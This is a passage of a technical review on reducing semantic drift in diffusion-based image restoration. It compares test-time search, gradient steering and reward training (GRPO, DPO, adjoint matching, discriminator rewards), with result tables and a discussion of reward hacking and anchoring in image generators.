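The groups are meant to let particles explore different faces before they compete. At the same base interval, though, both methods replace all eight particles with copies of one every 16 steps. Fork-join search also selects between those points, with about 250 rounds per run compared with about 62, so some of its advantage may come from using the reward more often. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because fork-join search also did better at every interval from 1 to 256 steps in a two-dimensional toy problem.

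The table gives results for filling a 96×96-pixel box and for fourfold enlargement. Identity distance (lower is better) is the AdaFace distance between the restored face and the true photograph, which the search never uses.

| Method | Identity distance, box | PSNR, box | Identity distance, enlargement | PSNR, enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0.739 | 27.93 | 1.042 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.584 | 28.20 | 0.915 | 25.14 |
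| Reward gradient | 0.475 | 27.96 | 0.573 | 25.13 |
| Greedy search | 0.349 | 28.22 | 0.460 | 25.24 |
| Fork-join search | 0.308 | 28.29 | 0.380 | 25.26 |

Eight particles need 8,000 evaluations of the diffusion model instead of 1,000. The particles run in parallel, so the time grows less than eightfold. In a timing test with a base interval of 8 steps, fork-join search took 241 seconds, best-of-8 took 180 and the solver alone took 55.

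Intervening early helped. Best-of-8 generated as many candidates but could only choose among finished faces, and it achieved about a third of the improvement in the box and a fifth in the enlargement.

PSNR hardly changed, as expected if identity depends on fine differences that contribute little to the total pixel error. The small change also means the search did not recover the original picture. In one example, the restored face looks like the same person as the true face but lacks its smile. A reference photograph gives a lot of information about who someone is and very little about their expression at another moment, so this reward can correct the first kind of drift but not the second.

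Results got worse when Farahbakhsh and colleagues heavily blurred the reference used as side information. The identity distance for fourfold enlargement rose from 0.380 to 0.53, still about half that of the solver alone. A photograph of the wrong person would be a harsher test. The search always keeps the top scorer, which corresponds to a tilt with $\beta$ near zero, so it relies completely on the reference even when the reference is unreliable. In the road-sign example, always following a witness who is right 55% of the time gives the wrong number 45% of the time, whereas always answering "80" is wrong only 40% of the time.

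### A reward has to add information

The same paper tests captions as side information on 25 ImageNet photographs. ChatGPT wrote a one-sentence description of each. The tests used damage severe enough to hide the subject, as in 32-fold enlargement, because a caption adds little when the animal is already recognisable. The reward was ImageReward, a network trained on human ratings of generated images, including how well the images match their prompts. Each search used four particles, or 4,000 model evaluations.

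The metric was the similarity between the restored and true images in CLIP's feature space, so it came from a different network than the reward. For 32-fold enlargement, similarity rose from 0.731 for the solver alone to 0.788 with best-of-4 and 0.801 with fork-join search. For large holes, it rose from 0.871 to 0.882 and 0.901 respectively, and fork-join search also raised PSNR from 19.86 to 20.75. The ranking of the searches was less stable than with faces. On motion blur, best-of-4 had a higher PSNR than fork-join search (19.24 against 18.61). With only 25 images, differences of this size between search methods could easily be due to chance.

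The captions helped only as far as they were specific. When the caption mentioned a golden retriever, the restored animal matched the original much better, whereas the caption "white dog" produced a dog that was not necessarily a golden retriever.

The most informative experiment is a control that changes only how a candidate is chosen. Farahbakhsh and colleagues generated several candidates for each damaged image using Stable Diffusion, with the caption as its prompt, and a solver called DAPS that fitted the images to the measurement. They then kept either the candidate that best fitted the measurement or the one with the highest ImageReward score for the caption.

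| Task | Metric | Solver alone | Best fit to measurement | Best fit to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a box | PSNR | 18.21 | 18.02 | 19.51 |
| Filling a box | CLIP similarity | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.893 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | PSNR | 19.86 | 20.05 | 20.30 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | CLIP similarity | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.789 |

For the box, the extra candidates helped only when the reward included information about the missing region. All the candidates fit the visible pixels about equally well, and the remaining differences in fit are mostly noise. Choosing the best fit is therefore close to choosing at random, and can even favour an image that reproduces the noise. The fall from 18.21 to 18.02 is small enough to be chance, but the rise to 19.51 corresponds to about a quarter less squared error.

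The paper concludes that selecting by measurement fit fails to improve on the solver. This conclusion is too strong for Gaussian blur, where such selection improved both metrics slightly. A blurred image contains some information about every part of the scene, and an approximate solver may not have used all of it.

The caption was not new to the system either, because Stable Diffusion already had it as a prompt. If a generator sampled perfectly from the posterior given both the measurement and the caption, tilting by the caption again would count the same evidence twice. The improvement therefore suggests that the generator used its prompt poorly. A useful reward has to contain information that the candidates don't already reflect, whether or not the system has received it in another form.

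### One face network on both sides of the test

The face results have a weakness that the caption results don't, because AdaFace supplies both the reward and the metric. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the improvement isn't reward hacking, because the reward compares the restored face with the reference photograph, while the metric compares it with the true one.

This rules out the most basic problem, since the search never optimises the reported number directly. But AdaFace is trained to give two photographs of one person similar feature vectors. If a restored face had an odd texture that AdaFace encodes as part of the person's identity, its vector would move closer to those of both photographs, and the metric would improve even though a human viewer saw no better likeness.

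One of the paper's ablations partly addresses this by using FaceNet, a different face-recognition network, for the search while still measuring the result with AdaFace.

| Task | Solver alone | Search with FaceNet | Search with AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a box | 0.739 | 0.534 | 0.308 |
| 12-fold enlargement | 1.23 | 0.962 | 0.603 |
| Heavy motion blur | 1.21 | 0.945 | 0.545 |

With FaceNet as the independent reward, the search kept between 40% and 48% of the improvement, which is good evidence that it recovers identity. The rest of the improvement could come from AdaFace being the better network or from quirks that the reward and the metric share. The two explanations can't be separated from these numbers alone, but measuring the AdaFace results with FaceNet would help. The FaceNet search also lowered PSNR in the box from 27.93 to 26.55, a drop that the main results don't show.

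A second ablation and the main experiment report different identity distances on the box task, 0.372 and 0.308, for the same stated settings of eight particles and a base interval of 16. This difference is larger than the one between greedy and fork-join search on that task. However, fork-join search won on all six face tasks with the two main solvers, so its lead is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

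The paper's test on knee scans used a reward with no neural network, so a face network could not have produced the gains. The system reconstructed a magnetic resonance scan from a sixteenth of the usual data, with a second scan of the same knee at a different contrast setting as side information. The reward was normalised mutual information, which measures how well the brightness of one scan predicts the brightness of the other. Fork-join search raised PSNR by 0.46 decibels, and by 0.39 when the two contrasts swapped roles. These gains are modest and come from 14 slices.

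### Gradients instead of selection

In the face experiments, steering a single sample by the reward's gradient took about as many denoising steps as running the solver alone. On the box task, it gave an identity distance of 0.475, which was better than best-of-8 but worse than either search method. With DAPS as the solver and tenfold enlargement, however, the gradient method did better than fork-join search, with a distance of 0.579 compared with 0.654.

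Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the random noise fixed and varied the gradient's strength. This changed wrinkles and facial lines but not the overall structure of the face. Different starting noises gave differently structured faces. A gradient can therefore refine a face that is already roughly right, but it is unlikely to correct a sample that has started towards the wrong person.

Strong gradients also produced visible artefacts, especially with solvers that take only 100 or 200 steps. Recognition networks respond to tiny pixel patterns that mean nothing to people, and a gradient pushes the image towards those patterns. The paper suggests that later denoising steps remove some of them, which would explain why the 1,000-step solver was less sensitive to strong gradients. Selection is less prone to this problem because it only chooses among images that the solver produced without gradient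 guidance.

### Searching over starting noise

In text-to-image generation, the prompt is the only standard for an image's content. Ma and colleagues ran their search on the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, which ordinarily takes 30 model evaluations to generate an image. The search used another 2,880 evaluations per prompt, enough to generate 96 complete candidates from different starting noises.

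They compared several rewards, which they call verifiers. One predicts how people would rate an image's beauty and does not use the prompt. CLIPScore measures agreement between image and prompt, and ImageReward predicts a more general human preference. A fourth verifier averages an image's ranks under the other three. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the chosen images out of 100 as an independent check. The table shows the results of random search on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a general test set.

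| Reward used to choose | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images for beauty made them match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for CLIPScore made them slightly less beautiful. Ma and colleagues call this *verifier hacking*, meaning that a search exploits the bias of its verifier and other measures get worse. Gemini's grade still rose in every case. They point out that the selected images are still ones the generator would produce, unlike the collapsed outputs that can follow heavy training on a reward.

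Gemini's overall grade also includes much besides correct content, so a higher grade is weak evidence of less semantic drift. With the average-rank verifier and 64 rounds of search, accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.35 to 93.83, originality from 67.58 to 75.38, and emotional resonance from 73.99 to 79.34. Visual quality barely changed, and internal consistency did not change. Accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain across the five categories.

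T2I-CompBench gives clearer results because it checks content directly, using separate vision models to test whether images have the colours, textures, numbers of objects and spatial arrangements that the prompt asks for. A search of 1,920 evaluations guided by ImageReward raised the score for spatial relations from 0.243 to 0.315 and for counting from 0.617 to 0.679. Search guided by the aesthetic verifier lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583. Search improved content when the reward depended on the prompt, but even the best spatial score was low.

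Verifier hacking was more serious on ImageNet, where the prompt is only a class such as "volcano". Ma and colleagues chose the image that a classifier assigned most confidently to its class. As the search grew, more of the images looked realistic, but the set covered less of the variety in real photographs, and past a certain point its Fréchet distance got worse. Each image was a better example of its class than the one it replaced, but the classifier scored images individually, so its scores did not measure the loss of variety across the set.

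The two local searches, over nearby noises and over sampling paths, lost less variety than random search but raised the chosen scores more slowly. With FLUX, random search got the best Gemini grade for every verifier. Local search therefore seems to preserve more variety because it optimises less aggressively. When Ma and colleagues let the search over nearby noises take larger steps, it lost variety too.

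Another experiment followed the verifier's gradient back to the starting noise. Each iteration took about three times as much computation as one without gradients, and at equal computation the method had no significant advantage on ImageNet. The researchers expect gradients to be more useful for finer-grained tasks such as inpainting.

### Starting from an existing restoration

A restoration method can also choose its starting noise without drawing dozens of candidates. *ReGuidance* (Karan, Shah and Chen, 2025) starts with a finished restoration from any solver. It runs the generator's deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that corresponds to that image, then runs diffusion posterior sampling forwards from that noise without adding new randomness. The only reward is agreement with the measurement.

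They tested this on 100 ImageNet pictures, using holes of up to 191×191 pixels, or 56% of the image. They evaluated the results with two metrics that the method does not optimise. LPIPS compares each restoration with the true image, and CMMD measures realism by comparing the CLIP features of the whole set with those of real photographs. Lower is better for both.

| Initial restoration (largest holes) | LPIPS, before → after | CMMD, before → after |
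|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 0.418 → 0.376 | 1.103 → 0.628 |
| DDRM | 0.426 → 0.372 | 1.164 → 0.616 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 0.393 → 0.386 | 0.720 → 1.107 |

The first two solvers' outputs became much more realistic and moderately closer to the true image, while the third's became less realistic. With smaller holes, all three solvers improved on both metrics. Results for enlargement were much worse, with only 3 of 12 scores improving across the three solvers at 8-fold and 16-fold. Karan and colleagues suspect that the causes are poor initial restorations and numerical errors in the backward run, which the forward run then magnifies.

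They report computing time, up to six hours per run on one graphics processor, rather than the number of model evaluations. Each image needs a backward pass and a guided forward pass in addition to the original restoration.

These results show how realism can improve without removing much drift. The paper describes the new pictures as diverse, realistic and meaningfully different from the original scene. That is a good result when the goal is a believable picture, but it is semantic drift when the goal is to recover what the hole originally contained.

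Their theory helps to explain when the method can correct content. Take a distribution made of two equally likely bell curves centred at $Re$ and $-Re$, where $e$ is a unit vector and $R$ sets their distance from the origin. The truth is the first centre, and the measurement is a single number, $y=\langle v,Re\rangle$, for some unit vector $v$. Suppose the initial restoration already fits $y$ exactly and is close enough to the correct centre. Then a slightly simplified version of the method moves it closer still, and as the assumed measurement noise goes to zero, the remaining distance shrinks by a factor that tends to

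$$\langle v,e\rangle^2$$

If $v$ is at 45° to $e$, for example, the distance halves.

The theorem assumes that the first restoration is already near the right answer and that $\langle v,e\rangle$ is not close to zero, meaning that the measurement itself distinguishes the two centres. Neither assumption holds in the difficult cases. A thumbnail that fits "30" and "80" equally well, for example, corresponds to $\langle v,e\rangle=0$, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

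A second theorem covers a toy version of inpainting in which each coordinate independently takes one of two typical values. In this setting, the method moves the visible coordinates to their measured values. The proof shows that the hidden coordinates return to the values the initial restoration gave them, so if that restoration put an "80" in the hole, the output has an "80" too.

This behaviour requires the deterministic sampler, because added noise makes the result depend less on the starting point. When Karan and colleagues used a random sampler on the DAPS restorations, LPIPS rose to 0.470, worse than before they applied the method.

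### Optimising restorations for human preference

The searches so far used a reference photograph, a caption, a prompt or the measurement. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration* (AAAI 2026), Li, Li and colleagues instead seek restorations that people like better, without retraining any model.

Their method takes a restored image, adds a moderate amount of noise and denoises it with several diffusion models to get variants. They limit the noise because larger amounts visibly changed the structure of the scene. Three networks that score image quality without a reference (MUSIQ, MANIQA and Q-Align) then pick the best variant, $x^+$, and the worst, $x^-$. Finally, FLUX generates a new version under a gradient from the loss

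$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,d(\hat x_0,x^+)-\gamma\,d(\hat x_0,x^-)\big)$$

where $d$ measures similarity, $\hat x_0$ is the current estimate of the finished image and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. It acts only on fine detail, while a second term keeps the coarse structure close to the first restoration. The final stage takes about 45 seconds per image with FLUX or 26 with Stable Diffusion 3. Li and colleagues don't give the cost in model evaluations.

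The experiment covered 12 combinations of restoration models and tasks, including denoising, enlargement and rain removal. On the three metrics used to select the variants, the new images scored better than the originals in 34 of 36 comparisons. On three other quality metrics, they scored better in 20 of 36, which is close to chance. Of these three, LIQE improved in 10 of 12 cases and the other two in only 5 each. Much of the apparent gain therefore seems to be specific to the metrics used for selection.

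In one study, eight image-processing researchers each selected preferred and rejected variants, and the method optimised the images accordingly. They preferred the results to the original restorations in most comparisons, but had no clear preference between images optimised from their own choices and images optimised from the metrics' choices. The study supports the claim that the method makes restorations more attractive to experts, although the same people supplied the preferences and judged the results.

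None of the six metrics compares the result with the true scene. This is a serious gap for semantic drift, because higher MUSIQ scores went with slightly more hallucination in the *Hallucination Score* experiments. Preserving the coarse structure should prevent a house from turning into a pile of snow, but it is less likely to keep a small number on a sign correct, since "30" and "80" may differ by only a few fine strokes.

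### What freezing the weights isolates

When best-of-N or particle selection finds the right content, the generator must already have been able to produce it, but did so too rarely. The reward supplied evidence that the sampler lacked or did not use. An improvement after training is harder to interpret because it could come from better selection or from something new in the weights.

Steering methods need more care because a gradient can move a sample outside the generator's usual range. Li and colleagues' method also uses a second generator, FLUX, which gives a deterministic restoration model textures it could not have produced alone.

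Search can't make up for a generator that is too weak. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that, at small computing budgets, a medium-sized model with search could outperform a larger model without it. The smallest model was so much weaker to begin with that search gave it only limited benefits.

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the generator may never produce the right picture, the reward may have missed it, or the search may have been too short. *ReGuidance* includes a check that started the method from the noise corresponding to the true image. LPIPS for the largest holes then fell to 0.290, compared with 0.372 for the best ordinary start, so the frozen generator could get much closer to the true image when given the right starting noise. But a deterministic sampler can reach almost any picture from some starting noise, so this result doesn't mean that random starts would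 often get that close.

In practice, the success of search depends on how often the generator produces the right content. If a perfect judge finds no image with the correct number among 96 independent candidates, a developer can be 95% confident that the generator draws it less than about 3% of the time. To find much rarer content, the developer needs far more candidates, evidence for steering the image before its content settles, or a generator with different weights.

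## Experiments that train the generator on a reward

Training on a reward changes the generator's weights so that it often produces high-reward images. A single sample may then contain content that a search would need thousands of candidates to find.

### How the weights change

Policy-gradient methods need only a score for each finished image, so the reward can come from any source. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, use GRPO to train an image restorer. For each damaged input, the restorer makes a group of $G$ images, and each image's reward $r_i$ becomes an *advantage* relative to the group:

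$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes the denoising steps behind images with positive advantages more probable, and the steps behind the others less probable, by moving the weights roughly along

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{t-1}\mid x^{(i)}_t\big)$$

For example, if three of eight restored signs read "30" and score 1 while the other five read "80" and score 0, the advantages are 1.29 and −0.77. If all eight read "80", every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. The formula also needs a probability for each step, which a deterministic sampler doesn't provide, so Tang and colleagues add randomness to their flow model's sampler during training.

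If the reward is differentiable, a developer can backpropagate it through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Each image then provides much more information, because the gradient shows how every pixel affects the score. But backpropagating through many steps takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable. *Bird-SR* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes gradients through only the last step when training on real photographs.

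Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of images but no reward model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, build on a version for diffusion models whose loss is essentially

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\big[\,e_\theta(x^+)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)-e_\theta(x^-)+e_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $e_\theta(x)$ is the squared error in predicting the noise added to image $x$ at a random step, $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the same error for a frozen copy of the original generator, and $T$ is the number of steps. The loss falls when the generator gets better at denoising the preferred image $x^+$ than at denoising the rejected image $x^-$, compared with the frozen copy. Only the difference matters, so the loss can also fall while the generator gets worse at both.

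Adjoint matching uses the reward's gradient without differentiating through the network that it trains. It generates an image with a random sampler, computes the gradient of the reward at the finished image, and carries that gradient back along the path using the frozen original. Training then fits the change in velocity to the result by squared error:

$$v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\;\approx\;-\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2}\,a_t,\qquad a_1=-\frac1\beta\nabla r(x_1)$$

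Here $t=1$ is the finished image, $a_t$ is the gradient carried back to time $t$, and $\sigma(t)$ is the strength of the sampler's noise. The method needs a memoryless noise schedule, under which the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise. With that schedule, the optimum is the tilted distribution $p^*$, and the trained generator also works with an ordinary deterministic sampler.

### A reward learned from the training images

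Beltran-Velez and colleagues, whose two propositions show how little a low matching loss can guarantee, looked for a reward that would correct a generator without any human judgements. At $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)}$. It therefore equals the data distribution exactly when, up to a constant,

$$r(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)}$$

Nobody can compute this ratio directly, but a classifier can estimate it. If a network $D$ learns to tell real images from the generator's samples, its best possible output is $D(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p(x))$, the probability that $x$ is real. The logit of that output, $\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$, equals the reward above. The method, Discriminator-Guided RL, trains the classifier once, freezes it, and then uses adjoint matching to train the generator with the classifier's logit as the reward.

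For example, suppose 2% of hands in real photographs look malformed (because of blur or an odd angle) but 10% of generated hands do. The ideal classifier's logit is $\log(0.02/0.10)\approx-1.61$ for malformed hands and $\log(0.98/0.90)\approx0.09$ for the rest. Tilting by these rewards multiplies the share of malformed hands by 0.2 and the share of other hands by 1.09, which brings malformed hands down to 2%.

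The classifier must not separate the images by irrelevant details. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained one from scratch that reached 95% accuracy on held-out images, yet it gave the worst results of the designs they compared. Their standard classifier uses only the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They freeze DINOv2 and fit a linear function of its features for each class of image. Replacing the linear function with a small neural network worked about equally well, but fine-tuning DINOv2 made the reward worse at $\beta=1$.

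The researchers tested the method on four ImageNet generators (SiT, JiT, REPA and RAE). They trained the classifier for 10,000 steps and the generator for 3,000, whereas pre-training typically takes more than a million. Without guidance, SiT's Fréchet distance in Inception features (FID) fell from 9.38 to 2.62, and its distance in the features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, fell from 88.2 to 19.3. Once the researchers had tuned the reward's strength, the distance fell for all 16 combinations of the four generators and four feature networks.

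However, most people use guidance, which already closes much of the gap. With the best guidance setting for each generator, 14 of the 16 distances still fell, but by less, and the other two, the FIDs of SiT and REPA, rose slightly. Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that using guidance during reward training often made the training unstable.

Every generator's average score also rose on each of four preference models not used in training, with and without guidance. In the sample images, a spider's body and a koala's face became better defined. These results suggest that part of what people like about reward-trained images is ordinary realism that the training photographs already contained. They are weaker evidence about semantic drift, because the only input was a class label and the tests didn't count errors of content.

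Weighting the reward more heavily than the theoretical setting of $1/\beta=1$ helped up to a point. The distance in DINOv2 features was lowest when $1/\beta$ was between 5 and 10. At 20, coverage (the share of real images that have a generated image close by) fell, and at 40 the outputs collapsed onto a narrow set of high-scoring images. The hand example shows why a strong tilt narrows the output. Suppose an unusual but real pose makes up 4% of the photographs and 5% of the generated images. At $1/\beta=1$ the tilt corrects the share to 4%, but at $1/\beta=10$ it would cut it to about 0.5%. The best practical setting may exceed 1 because 3,000 steps of training don't reach the target distribution.

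Beltran-Velez and colleagues then trained both the original and the corrected generators on ImageReward, the preference model from the search experiments. When brightness, saturation and other simple statistics had changed by similar amounts, the corrected generators scored higher on HPSv2, a different preference model. Their realism had already been repaired, so preference training had less to fix. In the original generators, weak preference training left structural errors, including a dog's malformed face, and strong training fixed some of them but made the pictures brighter and whiter.

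### Can ordinary training copy the result?

Reward training lets a generator learn from its own best images, so these improvements might come from better examples rather than from a better objective. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested this by distillation. They generated images with a teacher, REPA after Discriminator-Guided RL, and used ordinary flow matching to train a student on those images, starting from the original REPA.

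The student improved quickly and then levelled off well short of the teacher in all four feature spaces. By then it had trained for over 900,000 steps on more than 50 million of the teacher's images, over 150 times as many as the reward training used. In an earlier version of the experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the teacher had trained on ImageReward, and a student trained by score matching on its samples also levelled off well below the teacher's reward.

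This result is strong evidence against limited capacity or limited data as the explanation. The student had the teacher's architecture, so some setting of its weights would have matched the teacher exactly, and it had a practically unlimited supply of images to imitate. The remaining difference is how training used those images, which supports the argument that a matching loss penalises the wrong errors.

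But the experiment doesn't show which property of the loss is responsible. The student trained on roughly 55 images per step, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues argue that random noise dominates the matching gradient once the remaining error is small. Larger batches or a lower learning rate might therefore narrow the gap. The gap would still be a practical failing of flow matching, since 900,000 steps of imitation did not match the result of 3,000 steps of reward training.

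### Errors that the features leave in place

A classifier that works on features can correct only errors that affect those features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image, and let $p^\phi$ and $p^\phi_{\text{data}}$ be their distributions over generated and real images. The ideal target is then

$$p^*(x)=p(x)\,\frac{p^\phi_{\text{data}}(\phi(x))}{p^\phi(\phi(x))}$$

Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the generator, measured by KL divergence, that gives the features the right distribution. So if "30" and "80" had identical features, a generator that drew "80" too often would keep doing so even with a perfect classifier and perfect training.

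Real feature networks rarely give two different images identical features, but they vary in which differences they make easy to detect. The table shows Fréchet distances for REPA after training with classifiers based on different networks, all at $\beta=1$. Lower is better, and distances are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier based on | Distance in Inception | Distance in DINOv2 | Distance in DINOv3 | Distance in SigLIP |
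|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original REPA) | 6.43 | 159 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 2.14 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 14.3 |
| DINOv3 | 3.02 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| SigLIP | 2.34 | 87.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 |
| Inception | 5.68 | 151 | 62.0 | 29.9 |

Rewards based on DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP (a network trained on images with text) improved the distance in every space, so the gains aren't specific to the network that supplied the reward. The reward based on Inception barely improved the distance, even in Inception's own space. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that Inception, which was trained only to classify objects, doesn't represent visual structure in a form that a linear classifier can use.

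Even with perfect features, this method wouldn't fix drift in restoration, because it trains the generator to produce each kind of image in the right proportion. A restorer that matched the exact posterior for the blurred road sign would still draw the wrong number 48% of the time.

### Rewarding closeness to the true image

A restorer's training set usually contains the true image for every degraded input, so a reward can compare the restored image with the true one. *Hallucination Score* trains the super-resolution systems SeeSR and PASD this way. Its reward is the similarity between the two images in DINOv2's intermediate layers, plus a small term based on the quality network MUSIQ. The reward uses no human preferences between restorations, and people's opinions affect it only through the ratings used to train MUSIQ.

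Training backpropagated the reward through the denoising steps and changed only a small set of added weights. It ran for 200 training steps of 32 images each. On the main test set, the average score GPT-4o gave SeeSR rose from 2.99 to 3.85 out of 5, where higher means less hallucination. PASD's score rose from 2.54 to 3.74. The restored images also became sharper, so blur doesn't explain these gains.

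Pixel accuracy went down, with SeeSR's PSNR falling from 23.68 to 23.02 decibels, or about 16% more squared error. On a separate set of real photographs, SeeSR's score rose from 2.92 to 3.69 while its PSNR fell from 25.15 to 23.87. One would hope for this if the generator had learned to put plausible texture in the wrong place rather than plausible objects, but the main evidence that it did is GPT-4o's judgement.

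The results of the ablation depend heavily on which comparison is made. Each row gives the scores for SeeSR after training on a different reward. Higher is better on every measure except LPIPS, where lower is better.

| Reward | PSNR | LPIPS | MUSIQ | Hallucination Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SeeSR) | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| DINOv2, last layer | 24.66 | 0.426 | 31.7 | 4.25 |
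| DINOv2, intermediate layers | 23.51 | 0.251 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| DINOv2, intermediate layers, plus MUSIQ | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| Squared error | 25.94 | 0.453 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Squared error plus MUSIQ | 25.63 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

The last row shows that pixel accuracy and visual quality are not enough to judge a restorer. Both measures improved on the original SeeSR, and the MUSIQ score was the highest in the ablation, but the Hallucination Score was by far the worst. This may be because squared error favours a smooth picture and only weakly penalises faint patterns added to it. The generator could then add any patterns that raised the MUSIQ score, whether or not they belonged in the scene.

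Features from the last layer gave the best Hallucination Score, 4.25, but the images were blurred. These features mostly encode what an image contains, so a reward based on them probably does little to restore texture. Intermediate layers kept more detail. With those layers, doubling the weight on MUSIQ from the chosen value raised MUSIQ to 73.4 but lowered the Hallucination Score to 3.61.

### What the true image can teach

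The true image is available during training but not when someone uses the restorer, so for an ambiguous input, training can teach only which answer earns the most reward on average. Suppose a restored road sign earns 1 point when its number matches the true one. Over all thumbnails like the one in the example, "80" averages 0.6 points and "30" averages 0.4. At $\beta=0.5$, the tilt multiplies the odds of "80" by $e^{0.2/0.5}\approx1.49$, which raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.69 and lowers the error rate from 48% to 46%. With $\beta$ near zero, even this reward lowers the error rate only to 40%, the lowest possible rate for any method that uses only the thumbnail.

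The improvements in the Hallucination Score must therefore have other causes, such as training the generator to use evidence in its input that it had not been using, or to make safer guesses.

Tang and colleagues tested content more directly by asking questions about the restored picture. Their system is a multimodal language model that restores a corrupted image and then answers questions using both versions. They trained the restorer with GRPO, rewarding similarity to the true image in both SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and CLIP features. In one example, the trained system restored a dark, compressed street scene clearly enough to show that a car was facing left, whereas the original model had answered that the car was going straight.

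The paper reports that restorations made without the CLIP reward could look coherent but have the wrong content. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the most heavily corrupted images was 67.7% with both rewards and 62.2% with SSIM alone. These percentages fit a test of 164 questions, in which case the difference is nine answers and could be due to chance. On lightly corrupted images, the version without the CLIP reward did slightly better. Testing a restorer by what people or models can correctly learn from its output is a more useful contribution than this result.

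### Preferences with and without an anchor

Developers who train a restorer to produce images people like usually add an *anchor*, a term that ties the output to the input or the true image. Three methods show what happens without it.

Cai and colleagues apply DPO to separate regions of an image. They found that people may prefer a picture for its overall sharpness even though part of it is invented, and ordinary DPO then rewards the invented detail too. Their system makes four versions of each enlargement and divides them into objects with a segmentation network. Ten specialists picked the best and worst version of each of 2,500 regions, and training weighted each region by its area. The specialists also flagged automatic descriptions that didn't fit a region, and the system used these as prompts for what to avoid.

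A second version of the method replaces the specialists with eight automatic metrics. Four measure closeness to the true image and act as the anchor, while the other four measure quality alone. Without the anchor, PSNR on one set of real photographs fell from 27.92 to 25.36, which means squared error rose by about 80%.

Fan and colleagues train on two kinds of input. One is synthetic pairs, for which the true image is known. They add noise to this image, have the network restore it in one step, and penalise the LPIPS distance between the restored image and the true one. They also reward quality, as measured by the ClipIQA network, but only until the restored image scores as high as the true one. This cap removes one incentive for reward hacking.

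Real low-resolution photographs have no known true image, so for them the anchor is the output of a frozen copy of the original restorer, compared in DINOv2 features. This can stop training from introducing new content errors, but it also discourages correcting existing ones. If the original restorer turned a "30" into an "80", the anchor favours keeping the "80".

Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Information Asymmetry*, restore badly degraded images of faces with a system called Pref-Restore. Their reward combines three models of human preference with three comparisons to the true face: identity measured with the face-recognition network ArcFace, LPIPS, and the positions of facial landmarks. The training method, DiffusionNFT, adds noise to the generator's own outputs and applies a matching loss that pulls the velocities towards outputs with high rewards and away from those with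 low rewards. It improved all the rewards steadily, whereas GRPO became unstable on the same combination. DiffusionNFT was more reliable here even though Beltran-Velez and colleagues had suggested that methods which turn rewards into a matching loss might keep some of that loss's weaknesses.

The table shows each restorer before training, after training on quality or preference alone, and after training with the full anchor. The quality score is ClipIQA for the two Bird-SR rows and MUSIQ for the others. A lower LPIPS means the output is closer to the true image.

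| Method | Quality: before, no anchor, anchor | LPIPS: before, no anchor, anchor |
|---|---|---|
| DSPO, automatic version | 64.7, 68.6, 65.8 | 0.297, 0.353, 0.287 |
| Bird-SR on ResShift | 0.407, 0.535, 0.465 | 0.316, 0.399, 0.314 |
| Bird-SR on DiT4SR | 0.550, 0.541, 0.565 | 0.331, 0.355, 0.322 |
| Pref-Restore | 74.2, 76.3, 75.5 | 0.418, 0.510, 0.397 |

Without an anchor, every restorer moved further from the true image. In three of the four rows, the quality score rose at the same time, which is consistent with reward hacking. The exception was DiT4SR, a much larger model than ResShift. Fan and colleagues describe training on the reward alone as a significant perceptual gain, but DiT4SR's ClipIQA score fell slightly, even though ClipIQA was the reward.

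The anchors undid the damage but lowered quality somewhat. On ResShift, a smaller restorer, the anchored version kept slightly less than half the increase in ClipIQA. However, the recovery in LPIPS is weak evidence of faithfulness, because all three methods include LPIPS in the anchor and because LPIPS tracked hallucination poorly in the *Hallucination Score* measurements.

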